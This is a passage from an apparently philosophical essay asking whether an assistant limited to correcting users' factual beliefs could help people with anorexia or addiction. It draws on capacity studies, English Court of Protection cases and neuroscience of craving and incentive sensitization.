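Varga and Steglich-Petersen answer that a theory is better if it explains the same behaviour in the same way in every patient. That is a reason to look for such a theory, but it isn't evidence that one is true. Different causes can lead to the same diagnosis, and Varga and Steglich-Petersen concede that anorexia might need to be split into several categories. Their stronger answer is that if fear alone is enough to keep Johanna from eating, it could also be enough in a patient who believes that she is overweight, and her belief might then be only a by-product. To find out, someone would have to change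 the belief and see what happened to the behaviour.

If fear does drive some patients, the rule may still help them. Jefferson (2024), in *"Terminal Anorexia", Treatment Refusal and Decision-Making Capacity*, separates two reasons why patients refuse treatment. Some are too frightened of gaining weight to go through with a programme that requires it, even though they do not wholeheartedly value thinness. When such a patient asks for help losing weight, she may not endorse that goal, and she may well also want to recover. An assistant could support her wish to recover without telling her what to want. Other patients refuse because they care more about being thin than about staying alive, and they may have no wish to recover for the assistant to support.

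### What Tan's patients cared about

The main evidence for a change in values comes from interviews. In *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006) studied ten female patients aged 13 to 21, along with eight sets of parents, to find out what in the patients' thinking might affect their competence to refuse treatment. They also gave each patient the MacCAT-T, a semi-structured interview that is the standard research test of this competence. It assesses whether a patient understands the medical information, appreciates that it applies to her, can reason about her options and can express a choice, but it doesn't count any choice as wrong.

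Grisso and Appelbaum (2006) summarize the results in *Appreciating anorexia*. The patients generally understood what anorexia is and what it might do to them, and typically had no difficulty reasoning about treatment. White reports that one mother was convinced that patients' capacity to decide is heightened.

In the interviews, though, Tan and colleagues found problems that the test had not detected, which they sorted into difficulties with processing thoughts and changes in values. Some of the difficulties involved mistakes of fact. One participant knew that doctors thought she could die, but did not expect to die, because "you have to be really thin to die, and I'm fat". The wide reading would let an assistant correct her mistake.

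Some patients' values had changed. They cared more about avoiding weight gain than about anything else, including their health and their lives, and could accurately tell the interviewer how this might harm them. An assistant that explained the medical risks to such a patient would be telling her what she already knew.

Ten patients is a very small sample, and most people's values change between 13 and 21 without any illness. Elzakkers and colleagues later tested 70 adult women who had been ill for 8.6 years on average. Clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 diminished capacity, and the MacCAT-T gave nearly the same split, 43 to 25 (quoted in Yager, Gaudiani and Treem, 2022, *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*). Tarasenko-Struc, in *The Thin End of the Wedge*, adds that the most noticeable deficits were in appreciation,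 the ability to apply the facts to oneself.

Roughly a third of these severely ill women had impairments that may have included factual errors, and most of the rest passed the capacity assessment. But a patient can pass and still have some relevant facts wrong. For example, she may accept her diagnosis and its dangers but misperceive her body. The capacity studies show that many patients understand what starvation does to them, but they don't show that these patients' goal is free of factual mistakes.

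### Which values count as pathological

Tan and colleagues call values that come from the disorder rather than the person "pathological values". Because they agree that clinicians should not prescribe values, they ask where a value came from, not whether thinness is the wrong thing to care about. They compare what a patient cared about before she fell ill with what she cares about at the height of the illness. If a value clearly arises from the disorder, they say, it is not authentically hers, and a treatment decision based on it is suspect.

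A common objection is that calling these values pathological is circular. A woman is called ill partly because she puts being thin above her own survival, and clinicians may then discount that ranking because she is ill. In *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values*, Evans makes the related point that psychiatry itself classifies these values as pathological, so the classification cannot settle whether psychiatry is entitled to override them.

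Looking at the patient's history helps with the circularity, because when a value appeared does not depend on anyone's opinion of it. But a recent value need not be a defective one. People rank things differently after they convert to a religion or have children. Doctors generally respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a life-saving blood transfusion without asking whether the belief is older than the illness. Evans thinks the two cases have a great deal in common, since both patients may be legally competent adults acting on deep and long-standing commitments. Tarasenko-Struc points out that anorexia, unlike religious faith, is known for impairing the abilities people need to make their own decisions. That is a good reason to look closely at how a patient decides, but it does not show that a patient who decides carefully has the wrong values.

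The comparison with an earlier self also fails for some patients. Tarasenko-Struc presents a vignette about E, a 34-year-old woman who has idolised thin women, especially her mother, since adolescence. Being thin gradually became the most important thing in her life, and she gave up tennis, travel and most of her relationships for it. Her doctor warns her that she will die within a year without therapy, and she accepts the risk because she cannot imagine life without her anorexia. The vignette was written to make a point, but the point is fair. E valued thinness before she was ill, so clinicians cannot appeal to an earlier self with different values.

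Patients vary in how they see this. White quotes interviews by Hope, Tan and others in which one patient described a "real me" that she used to fight the anorexia, and another asked, "if that goes what am I left with?" The idea of a pathological value fits the first patient much better than the second.

"You want this because you are ill" is a claim about what caused a goal, and it can be true or false, so an assistant might be able to use Tan's idea without breaking the rule. A user who sees her weight loss purely as her own achievement may be wrong about its cause, and under the wide reading the assistant could tell her so. However, learning where a goal came from undermines it only for someone who minds its origin. The patient with a "real me" probably would mind, but E knows that she has anorexia and wants to keep it.

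One can also approach these patients without judging any value. *The ability to value* starts from the conflicting values that many of them report, such as caring enormously about being thin while not wanting to die. An assistant can point out that conflict and leave the user to resolve it. This is probably as close as the rule allows the assistant to come to questioning her goal, and it depends on her still valuing something that conflicts with that goal.

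### Anorexia as a passion

Fear and changed values may be parts of one condition. Charland presents this hypothesis, which he developed with Hope, Tan and Stewart, in *Anorexia Nervosa as a Passion*. He takes the concept of a passion from the French psychologist Théodule Ribot, who published a book on the subject in 1907. A passion in this sense lasts much longer than an emotion. It centres on a fixed idea, organises a person's life around a goal, and makes her prone to particular feelings as she pursues it. Ambition, jealousy and collecting are examples. A collector can feel greed, dread and delight in one afternoon, all from the same passion. Similarly, a patient's fear of gaining weight and her pride in losing it could both come from a fixed idea about being thin.

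On this account, reasoning works normally but serves the fixed idea. One patient explained that if you think you need to lose weight, the next logical step is to think about how. Another said, "I still can see facts as they are," but felt that she could no longer apply them to herself because emotions had taken over. Charland concludes that therapies which work on patients' thinking have limits in principle. If he is right, the rule has the same limits, since it only allows correcting beliefs.

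Charland calls this an empirical hypothesis, but his evidence is mostly a quotation from a patient for each feature of a passion. These quotations can show that the concept fits some patients, but not how many it fits or that a passion causes the starvation.

Tarasenko-Struc objects that the concept also covers too much. Romantic love and ambition can take over a life, yet nobody concludes that people in love are incapable of making decisions. He imagines a man so devoted to football that he would rather die than lose a foot. His value is bizarre, but doctors still could not amputate against his will. Charland's best answer is that patients themselves report losing control, so believing them is not paternalistic. This answers the objection for patients who report it, but E would deny having lost control of anything.

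### How the courts avoid judging values

Courts in England and Wales face a version of this problem when they apply the Mental Capacity Act 2005. They must presume that an adult can make her own decisions, and an unwise decision is not enough to rebut the presumption. She lacks capacity for a decision only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, "use or weigh" it, or communicate her decision. These criteria don't mention her values, so to find that she lacks capacity, a court must identify a fault in something other than what she wants, as the means-end-only rule also requires.

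In anorexia cases, judges usually find that the problem lies in the patient's ability to weigh information. *Anorexia, Capacity, and Best Interests* describes a 2012 case about a woman known as E (not the E discussed above). The judge, Jackson J, held that an obsessive fear of weight gain left her unable to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating. Her compulsion to keep calories out had become "the card that trumps all others". White notes that the judge himself recognised that a person with severe anorexia may be in a "Catch 22", because by deciding not to eat she proves that she cannot decide.

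Courts have ruled similarly in later cases. In 2020 a woman known as AB gave the court several reasons for refusing treatment, none of them about losing weight. According to Watkins, in *Northamptonshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust V AB [2020] EWCOP 40*, the judge found her intelligent and articulate, with clear insight into some of her difficulties. The judge still held that she could not use or weigh information about her need to gain weight. In 2023 another judge accepted that a patient known as FD knew she would die without food and fluids, but held that she could not weigh this because "the anorexia overwhelms everything". White objects that FD had other reasons for refusing treatment, including how terrible she found force-feeding, and that the judge did not explain how anorexia had overwhelmed those.

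Members of the public who watch these hearings have noticed the problem too. In Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024), one observer recalls how hard the psychiatrists found it to show that an eloquent patient lacked capacity. She wondered whether the court could ever find that someone with anorexia had capacity. The post replies that anorexia can severely distort a person's thinking about food while leaving her other thinking relatively intact. That may be true, but it does not give a judge a way to distinguish distorted weighing from undistorted weighing that favours thinness.

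"Unable to weigh" can mean two things. A patient may be so frightened that she cannot keep her health in mind when she thinks about eating, which is a failure of reasoning of the sort the fear model would predict. Or she may consider her health and decide that being thin matters more, which is a ranking of values. When a judge says that one consideration trumps all the others, either could be true.

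Courts can accept an unusual ranking. In another case, in 2015, a judge held that a woman known as C, who did not have anorexia, had capacity to refuse life-saving dialysis. One of her reasons was that with dialysis she would not regain her "sparkle". The judges in the anorexia cases may have decided differently because of evidence that fear had disabled the patients' thinking, in which case they applied the Act as Parliament wrote it. But if they did so because the patients' values seemed to come from an illness, they were applying Tan's idea of a pathological value and calling it a failure to weigh.

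The Court of Appeal held in 2024 that failing to believe something is not enough in itself to show incapacity. It reversed a 2023 decision that ST, a 19-year-old with a degenerative disease, lacked capacity because she did not believe her doctors about how precarious her condition was. ST had died by the time of the reversal.

Courts can openly discuss whether pursuing a goal is good for a patient, but the rule doesn't let an assistant do so. When a judge describes the patient's goal as a failure to weigh and finds that she lacks capacity, the judge must then decide what would be in her best interests. The judge may consider her welfare as well as her wishes, and sometimes decides against force-feeding her. An assistant could describe a user's goal in the same way, but the rule would still only let it correct her facts, and FD already knew the important ones.

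### Whether the ranking could be false

The rule would help more if "thinness matters more than anything" were itself a false belief. The philosopher Jonathan Pugh, whose argument White discusses, separates descriptive delusions, such as a starving woman's belief that her weight is not dangerous, from evaluative ones. The diagnostic criteria for anorexia seem to include an evaluative mistake, because they mention the "undue" influence of weight or shape on how a person judges herself. But a person may care more about her hair than her eyes, or the reverse, without being irrational, and no accepted standard sets how much either should count. Pugh adds that even if there are truths about value, they are much less precise than ordinary facts and less well understood. An assistant that told a user her ranking was false would be giving its own opinion about what is worth having, which the rule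 forbids.

"Thinness matters more to me than anything" is a different claim because it describes the speaker, and people can be wrong about themselves. White reports that Hope and colleagues think this happens in anorexia. A patient cannot rationally deny the evidence that she is dangerously underweight, but she also cannot bring herself to accept treatment. When doctors press her for a reason, the only consistent reason she can give is that she would rather risk death than gain weight. That sounds like a considered preference, but she may have arrived at it only to make sense of her fear.

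Under the wide reading, an assistant could ask such a user whether she would really prefer that, and remind her of anything she has said that suggests otherwise. Jefferson's frightened patients might then realize they had misdescribed themselves, but E, in Tarasenko-Struc's vignette, would say she had described herself correctly, and the assistant would have no factual mistake left to correct.

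## Addiction as a mistake about what the drug will give

Someone who quit a drug a year ago and now asks for help using it again usually has some idea of what it will be like. If she expects great pleasure and the drug will give her little, she wants it because of a mistaken prediction, which an assistant may correct under the wide reading. She may also be easier to persuade than a patient with anorexia, because she has already decided against the drug once.

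Suppose, using arbitrary numbers, that she expects 10 units of pleasure from using and knows that it will do her 6 units of harm. Using then looks worthwhile, since $10 - 6 = 4$. But if she will get only 2 units of pleasure, the true result is $2 - 6 = -4$. An assistant that corrected her forecast would remove her reason to use without criticising her goal. Partial correction would be enough if it brought her forecast below 6. The example assumes that she wants the drug for the pleasure she expects, and much of the argument about addiction is about whether that is true.

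### How a drug could teach a false forecast

Someone could take a drug hundreds of times and still be wrong about how much she enjoys it. One explanation comes from experiments on monkeys by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, which the philosopher Neil Levy describes in *Addiction as a disorder of belief* (2014). The monkeys learned that pressing a lever after a cue would earn them a reward such as juice, while the researchers recorded from midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. At first these neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned what the cue meant, the neurons fired at the cue instead. If the juice failed to come, their firing dropped below its resting rate.

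Many researchers conclude that these neurons signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. A brain could use this signal to learn. Let $V$ be the forecast, $r$ the reward and $\delta$ the error. After each experience the forecast changes to

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\delta, \qquad \delta = r - V,$$

where $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. If a food always gives a pleasure of 2, the forecast settles at 2 and the error disappears.

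Addictive drugs interfere with this process because they raise dopamine chemically, whatever the user expected. In effect, the system registers the drug as better than expected every time. David Redish built this idea into a computational model in 2004. In a simplified version, the error becomes

$$\delta = \max(r - V + D,\; D),$$

where $D$ is the drug's direct effect on the signal. The error can never fall below $D$, so the forecast keeps rising. Take a drug that always gives a pleasure of 2, and set $D = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Starting from zero, the forecast rises to 1.5, then to 2.25, and then by 0.5 with every further use. It passes 10 on the eighteenth use. Experience normally makes a forecast more accurate, but here it does the opposite.

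Holton and Berridge (2013), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, call theories of this kind learning accounts and reject them. On these accounts, as they describe them, the person wants pleasure, mistakenly believes at some level that the drug will supply it, and so wants the drug as a means. A symptom-driven goal with this structure would fit the means-end-only rule well.

The forecast of the drug's reward probably does not rise indefinitely, although it does in the model. Levy (2018), in *Addiction*, acknowledges evidence from animals and people that the dopamine system adapts at least partly to repeated drug use. He also cites a finding that drug cues and other reward cues produce dopamine responses of similar size. He suggests that some groups of neurons may still fail to adapt, but says nobody can yet be confident of this. The review *Reward prediction error in learning-related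 behaviors* says that the error signal is blunted in addiction, so the drug feels less pleasant and people take more of it. The forecast could still be too high even if it does not keep rising.

The phrase "at some level" is a bigger problem for an assistant. The model's $V$ is a quantity in a learning system, and it need not match what the person would say if asked. Holton and Berridge point out that many supporters of learning accounts deny that the system contains full-blown representations of the world. Holton and Berridge insist that a prediction must involve some kind of belief, but allow that it may be partial or implicit. A woman could therefore sincerely say that the drug will disappoint her while her learned value for it remains at 10, and an assistant that told her the same thing would only be agreeing with her.

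### Changing one's mind and changing it back

Levy's own theory involves beliefs that a conversation is more likely to influence. He starts with someone who has sincerely resolved not to use, but then meets a friend she used to take the drug with. The friend is a cue, and her dopamine system responds as if something unexpectedly good had become available.

Levy adopts a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce any mismatch, either by acting on the world or by revising its picture of the world. The woman still has an old picture from the time when she took the drug by choice and thought it worth taking. At first she may conclude only that an evening with her friend would be fun. The friend takes her to a place with stronger associations, which causes another mismatch and another small change of mind. At the end of this route, which Levy calls the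 "garden path", she judges that using is the best thing to do on this occasion. She then carries out a plan to get the drug as she would any other plan. Once she has used, or has spent long enough away from the cues, the drawbacks become prominent again and she goes back to thinking that she should abstain.

She may also need an excuse. A resolution has unstated exceptions. Someone who resolves to run every morning, for example, may reasonably stay at home when her partner is ill. Levy thinks that people with an addiction often persuade themselves that such an exception applies, because the day has been unusually stressful or because using just once won't hurt. He adds that a person without such an excuse might keep her resolution, since she has to make sense of her own behaviour. "Just this once won't hurt" is a forecast, so on the wide reading an assistant may dispute it.

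Levy looked for a theory of this kind because people with an addiction behave as if they have reasons for what they do. Getting an illegal drug can mean finding money, inventing a story for the family and travelling to a dealer. An irresistible urge might explain why someone accepts a drink from a friend, but it hardly explains this much planning. People with an addiction also use less when the price goes up, and alcoholics still respond to price after a first drink. Most people with an addiction eventually stop, often when something sufficiently rewarding competes with the drug.

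Others have collected similar evidence. Holton and Berridge note that airline pilots and anaesthesiologists who must pass frequent random drug tests to keep their jobs are remarkably good at giving up drugs. The philosopher Hanna Pickard, in *Denial in Addiction* (2016), cites treatment programmes that offer small prizes or payments for drug-free urine samples and achieve more abstinence than standard counselling. In laboratory experiments, people with an addiction often choose money over a drug. Many rats addicted to cocaine will give it up for saccharin or contact with another rat.

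All this is strong evidence against the view that people with an addiction cannot help using, but much weaker evidence that they have false beliefs. A person who knew exactly what the drug would give her, and valued it highly, would also buy less when the price rose. Levy mentions scholars who conclude that people with an addiction simply have unusual preferences. In the earlier example, random testing might stop a pilot from using by raising the expected loss from 6 to 20, even if the pilot's forecast of pleasure stayed at 10.

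The experience of American soldiers in Vietnam supports Levy's claim about cues more directly. Thousands came home addicted to heroin, but few continued to use it. Levy attributes this to how rarely they met the old cues in the United States. But they were also no longer at war, so the drug may no longer have served a purpose.

Most of Levy's evidence for the theory itself comes from neuroscience, and he admits that it is still somewhat speculative. He relies partly on experiments that link prediction error to delusions. Researchers have disagreed about whether those experiments used suitable comparison conditions, and *Delusions and prediction error* discusses this dispute. Levy also draws on research into ego depletion, the idea that self-control declines with use, though he considers this research very indirect support. In 2016, a joint replication attempt by 23 laboratories found little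 or no ego depletion effect.

Even if Levy is right, the rule may not help as much as the title *Addiction as a disorder of belief* suggests. "I ought to use today, all things considered" is a judgment about what is worth doing, not a prediction. Levy stresses that the woman learns nothing new before she reaches it, since she already knew the drug's attractions. She might have the same facts before and after her judgment changes, and only weigh them differently. In that case, an assistant could correct her excuses, or an outdated idea of how much she would enjoy the drug, but not how she weighs the facts.

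### Mistakes about the cost

A person can also be wrong about how much the drug will harm her. Suppose she correctly expects a pleasure of 2 but expects a harm of only 1, when the true harm is 6. Using still looks worthwhile to her, and an assistant that lowered her forecast of pleasure would be changing her accurate belief instead of her mistaken one.

Pickard thinks that mistakes of this kind are common in addiction, and that researchers have neglected them because they assumed that people were compelled to use. If someone doesn't know that a habit is harming her, it is not puzzling that she continues, and the harm may be hard to discover. To learn that smoking causes disease, people had to rely on large studies and trust those who reported them. It can be just as hard to work out what a drug is doing to one's own life. Pickard gives the example of a man who drinks partly because his marriage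 is unhappy, while his drinking helps to ruin the marriage. If he stops for a few weeks, the marriage will not recover at once, so it will seem that drink was not the problem.

An assistant could help this man by explaining why a few weeks without drink are a poor test, and it need not say whether he should drink.

But Pickard's main concern is denial, in which a person fails to believe something because believing it would be painful, even though the evidence would ordinarily be enough. She quotes a man who drank two and a half weeks after a haemorrhage in his oesophagus. He had convinced himself that scar tissue is stronger than normal tissue and that he now had "a super esophagus". Pickard compares such reports with those of eating-disorder patients who knew that others could die of their condition but thought, "it wouldn't happen to me."

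The man's belief about scar tissue is a factual error, and under the wide reading an assistant can say so. But his doctor had told him that he would die if he kept drinking. If he holds the belief because the truth is painful, stating the truth more clearly may give him more reason to avoid it. He could find another excuse or stop thinking about the subject. Pickard counts such avoidance as denial too, and it leaves the assistant with no false statement to correct. She quotes an alcoholic who ordered cocktails with dinner as carelessly as if they were ginger ale, and said that the consequences had not crossed his mind. An assistant could at least have reminded him of them.

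Pickard (2026) adds in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage With Nothing but Cocaine* that people may hide the costs from themselves to protect an identity as an addict. For some people this identity is a source of value, and giving it up would leave them unsure who they were. Pickard now treats denial as one of several explanations, along with self-medication, self-harm, identity and, in some people, brain pathology. In an interview on the philosophy podcast Overthink, *Addiction with Hanna Pickard*, she also describes people who recognise what the drug is doing to them but are in denial about how much they mind. An assistant could raise this too, since what someone cares about is a fact about that person.

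Correcting a false belief can also do harm. Pickard describes an informal study by the psychologist Robert West, who asked long-term smokers in the week they quit whether they were smokers or ex-smokers. Half said ex-smokers, which was optimistic, because about 75% of people who quit smoking relapse within a year. Six months later, half of those who had called themselves ex-smokers were still not smoking, while all of those who had called themselves smokers had relapsed. Perhaps the optimists were more determined or less dependent, but Pickard reports that larger studies by West and colleagues also link a non-addict identity with lasting abstinence. An assistant that answered "I'm an ex-smoker now" with the relapse statistics would be following the rule, but it might make relapse more likely.

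Pessimism about recovery may also do harm. Pickard's *Addiction and the meaning of disease* cites a study in which the strongest predictors of relapse were a lack of ways to cope and a belief that addiction is a brain disease. If someone infers from the disease model that she is bound to relapse, an assistant may tell her that most people with an addiction eventually stop.

### Forecasts made with and without craving

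George Loewenstein, Gary Badger and others tested whether people with an addiction misjudge the future. They studied 13 people who had stopped using heroin and were taking a substitute, buprenorphine. Jarrett (2007) describes the eight-week study in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*. Participants made real choices between sums of money and an extra dose of buprenorphine that they would receive in five days, when their next regular dose would be overdue. Sometimes they chose just before taking their regular dose, when they were craving, and sometimes just after it, when they were not.

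Participants valued the extra dose at a median of $60 when they were craving and $35 when they were not, although in both cases they would receive the same dose in the same state five days later. When they were craving and could have the extra dose at once, they valued it at $75. If $75 is a fair estimate of what the delayed dose would be worth to them when they received it, the $35 valuation was less than half the true figure. The sample is very small, and people who are craving may also think differently about money, but the choices had real consequences, so participants had a reason to answer carefully.

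*Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, a larger 2008 experiment led by Michael Sayette, found much the same. Sayette and colleagues assigned 98 smokers to three groups. Two groups predicted how much they would value smoking in a second session, when they would be craving strongly. One of these groups was craving strongly when it made the prediction, and the other was craving little. The third group attended only a high-craving session, for comparison. The smokers who were craving little when they made their predictions underestimated how much they would value smoking in the second session, unlike those who were craving strongly.

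These experiments show that forecasts vary with craving. But the learning account says that people expect too much from the drug, and the calm participants underestimated how much it would matter to them. They misjudged how strong their motivation would be. Neither experiment compared the pleasure people expected with the pleasure they got, so neither tests the claim that people expect to like the drug at 10 and then like it at only 2.

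The error these experiments did find could lead someone who has not used for a year to think she can use once and stop, because she underestimates how strongly she will want the drug afterwards. An assistant could correct that forecast by telling her about the experiments. There is much less evidence for a general warning that the drug will be less enjoyable than she remembers.

### Whether smoking relieves stress

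Many smokers believe that cigarettes calm them down, and here there is better evidence that the forecast is wrong. A 2014 meta-analysis in the *BMJ* by Gemma Taylor and colleagues covered 26 studies that measured smokers' mental health before they quit and at least six weeks later. Compared with people who kept smoking, those who quit became less anxious, less depressed and less stressed. The difference in stress was about a quarter of a standard deviation. A 2021 Cochrane review by Taylor and others covered 102 studies and again found small to moderate improvements, though it rated the certainty of the evidence from very low to moderate.

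The studies could not randomly assign people to succeed in quitting, so some may have managed to quit because their lives were already getting better. Still, if smoking reduced stress overall, those who quit should have become more stressed, and on average they did not.

The belief that smoking relieves tension is easy to acquire because it is partly true. A regular smoker becomes tense as nicotine leaves her body, and the next cigarette removes the tension. She correctly notices that she feels better after smoking, but she does not see that smoking helped to cause the tension. An assistant could explain this to her without telling her to quit. But if she replies that she wants a cigarette because she is tense now, she may be right that it will help.

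### When the calm hour ends

If a person's beliefs about a drug change with cues and craving, a belief that an assistant corrects on Monday morning may return on Friday night. Craving may also change how people think. In three studies, *The Push and Pull of Temptation* found that temptation led people to think in ways that supported self-control when they were not experiencing a drive such as hunger or drug craving, but the same kinds of thinking supported giving in when they were. Someone who is craving might therefore look for an exception in an assistant's explanation.

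Levy would probably accept this, since his theory predicts it. His remedy is to change the person's surroundings so that she meets fewer cues. He notes that treatment away from home often fails once people return to their old neighbourhoods. On his view, the best use of a calm period is to plan for less calm ones, for instance by deciding which places to avoid and whom to call. The rule allows an assistant to help with this as long as the user still aims to abstain. The assistant could also tell her that she is likely to change her mind when she sees certain friends, and that the change will feel like a fresh insight. This is a factual claim about her future judgements, and she may find it easier to remember than a claim about pleasure.

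This reply works less well if she first contacts the assistant on Friday night. By then she may already have made the judgement and be asking for help with the plan. The assistant can question her excuse and remind her of her resolution if she has mentioned it, but the cue is still there and, on Levy's theory, will keep pushing her towards the same conclusion.

### People who are not mistaken

Some people who want to use a drug are right about what it will give them. Pickard insists that drugs have real benefits, such as relieving pain, boredom and misery or making it easier to be around people, and that many of these benefits continue after a person becomes addicted. For someone who is poor, isolated and mentally ill, the relief may be large and there may be few alternatives. If she expects a benefit of 8 and gets 8, with a harm of 6, her forecast has no error to correct, and the drug still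 does her more good than harm. She may wrongly believe that there are no other sources of relief, in which case an assistant could tell her about them, but if she is right, it has no false belief to correct.

In the Overthink interview, Pickard quotes Jake, a patient of the doctor Gabor Maté. Jake said that he had cared more about cocaine than about his loved ones for the past 15 years, and "I don't know who to be without it." Pickard thinks it would be wrong to call this denial, because Jake knows what his values are. She would say that he ought to have different values for his own sake, and would talk to him about that with care. An assistant that follows the means-end-only rule could tell Jake that people in his position have built other lives, if he doubts it, but it cannot question his values, and his goal may well be a distorted end.

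Holton and Berridge raise a more general objection from relapse. People who have quit are much more likely to take up a drug than people who never started, and cues from their earlier life often prompt them to use again. If addiction came from ignorance of what drugs do, former users should be the least likely to take one up, because they know how nasty addiction is and how vulnerable they are to it, and they have already gone through withdrawal.

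The comparison with people who never started is not quite fair, since former users differ from them in many ways besides knowledge. The learning account can also accommodate the objection, because it predicts that experience will distort a person's forecast of pleasure. In the earlier example, the user's forecast was five times too high after eighteen uses. So the objection is strong against theories that people merely lack information about addiction, but it does not refute the theory that people learn something false from using drugs.

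A relapse without any expectation of pleasure would refute that theory, at least for some people. Holton and Berridge say that this happens and that people may relapse while seeing their drug as "nasty, damaging, and worthless in every respect". They attribute such relapses to a kind of wanting that does not depend on a forecast.

Some people say, while using a drug, that they know it is bad for them. Levy replied in a 2014 talk that people are often bad at telling what they believe, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's account, *Neil Levy on Addiction*. The account adds its own example of a smoker who says she knows that smoking is bad for her, then visits a hospital ward full of people with lung disease and realises that she had not fully understood it. This is plausible for some people, and it suggests that an assistant should not give up as soon as a user says "I know". But it is less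 plausible for a former user who has been a patient on that ward. And if a user's sincere statements are no guide to what she believes, an assistant that has only those statements cannot tell which belief to correct.

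## Addiction as wanting that does not depend on belief

People sometimes relapse on a drug they think is worthless, so they can want something they don't expect to enjoy. In 1993 the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed a theory that helps explain such relapses, called incentive sensitization. It holds that repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system over-responsive to drug cues without making the person like the drug more. If they are right, an assistant that follows the means-end-only rule could correct every mistaken prediction a user makes about a drug without weakening her craving.

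### Where the theory came from

Robinson and Berridge (2024) point out in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that nicotine is not strongly pleasurable, cocaine causes only weak withdrawal, and people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended. Researchers' earlier view, that people start taking drugs for pleasure and keep taking them to avoid withdrawal, does not explain these facts.

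Their own explanation began with a finding from the 1980s that some effects of a drug grow stronger with repeated doses, which researchers named sensitization. It contrasts with tolerance, in which people who take a drug repeatedly usually need more of it to get the same effect. Some animals were much more susceptible to sensitization than others, and taking the drug intermittently was important in producing it. In sensitized animals the drug released more dopamine than before, and the change could last for years after the last dose.

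Most researchers then believed that dopamine produced pleasure. If so, someone with a sensitized dopamine system should enjoy her drug more and need less of it, but nobody thinks addiction works that way. Berridge shared the belief until his own experiments undermined it. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do, so experimenters can estimate how much a rat likes a taste. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. Yet they still licked their lips when sugar solution reached their mouths, and they could still learn to dislike a sweet taste.

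Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting but not liking. Together with sensitization, this implies that a susceptible person can come to want a drug more and more while her enjoyment of it stays the same or falls. The extra wanting comes in bursts, mainly when she encounters a drug cue or vividly imagines using, and stress can strengthen them. Berridge usually puts this "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from the ordinary kind, in which someone wants an outcome because she judges that it would be good.

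Robinson and Berridge's theory is meant to explain only those drug users who keep having intense urges despite sincerely wanting to quit. They think many others use drugs for company, pleasure or relief and can stop if they choose. They cite an estimate that 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

### Two gaps

Wanting can exceed liking because of an ordinary mistake. In an example from *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Homer remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child, buys one as an adult, and finds it far too sweet. He wanted it more than he liked it, but no more than he expected to like it. If someone had convinced him beforehand that it would disappoint him, he probably wouldn't have bought it.

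*Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished philosophy paper, gives a different sort of example. Its author often plays solitaire during breaks from writing, decides that this game will be the last, and then starts another. By then the author is no longer enjoying the game and does not expect to enjoy the next one, so the desire to keep playing does not depend on a mistaken prediction of enjoyment.

Let $W$ be how strongly someone wants a thing, $F$ how much she expects to like it, and $L$ how much she does like it. Berridge and Aldridge (2009), in *Decision Utility, Incentive Salience, and Cue-Triggered "Wanting"*, call these by their economic names, decision utility, predicted utility and experienced utility. In Homer's case $W = F > L$, while in the solitaire player's case $W > F$. Only a gap between $W$ and $F$ refutes the view that addictive goals rest on a false forecast. But much of the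 evidence that wanting and liking differ shows only that $W$ exceeds $L$, which a false forecast could explain just as well.

### Rats that worked harder for the same sugar

Holton and Berridge rely most on experiments by Cindy Wyvell designed to separate wanting from expectation. Wyvell's rats learned to press a lever for sugar on some days, and on other days they learned that a certain noise meant free sugar. She then tested them with no sugar available, so that they could not learn anything new about it. Before the test, one group received tiny brain injections of amphetamine, which releases dopamine, and the other received an inactive substance.

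In silence, both groups pressed the lever equally often. When the noise came on, both pressed more, but the amphetamine group pressed more than four times as often as in silence, and over 50% more than the other group. The increase ended when the noise stopped. When the rats tasted sugar, their faces showed that both groups liked it equally.

If amphetamine had made the rats expect better sugar, they should have pressed more in silence too. So $W$ seems to have risen while $F$ stayed the same. One could object that the noise reminded the rats of the sugar, and amphetamine inflated their forecast only while they were thinking about it. The experiments with heroin users and smokers did find that people's forecasts about drugs vary with craving. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) reply that it would be strange for an animal to work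 out that a goal is valuable, abandon that conclusion as soon as a noise stops, and repeat this each time the noise returns. The reply is persuasive, but a rat cannot report what it expects, so the experiment measures $F$ only indirectly.

Wyvell also tested rats that had last received amphetamine ten days earlier. When they heard the noise, they still pressed twice as often as rats that had never had the drug. This is closer to the situation of someone who has quit, because the drug was gone and only the sensitization remained.

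### A cue for disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, made rats want something they had only ever found disgusting. (This Robinson is Mike, not Terry.) A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a solution about three times as salty as seawater ran into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that made them salt-deficient for the first time in their lives.

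The next day the lever slid out again, this time with no salt. On its first appearance the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, even though they had not yet tasted the salt while low on sodium. Once their sodium levels recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the lever.

This result counts against any theory on which wanting reflects only what an animal has learned about past rewards, because the rats had learned only that the lever signaled something nasty. But it is weaker evidence that wanting can exceed forecast liking. When they saw the lever, over 80% of the rats also made the lip-licking faces that go with liking. They may have begun to expect the salt to taste good, and when they later tasted it, it did. Their new wanting could then have matched an accurate forecast. Zhang and colleagues concede that their earlier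 salt experiment did not cleanly separate wanting from liking, since salt deficiency increased both.

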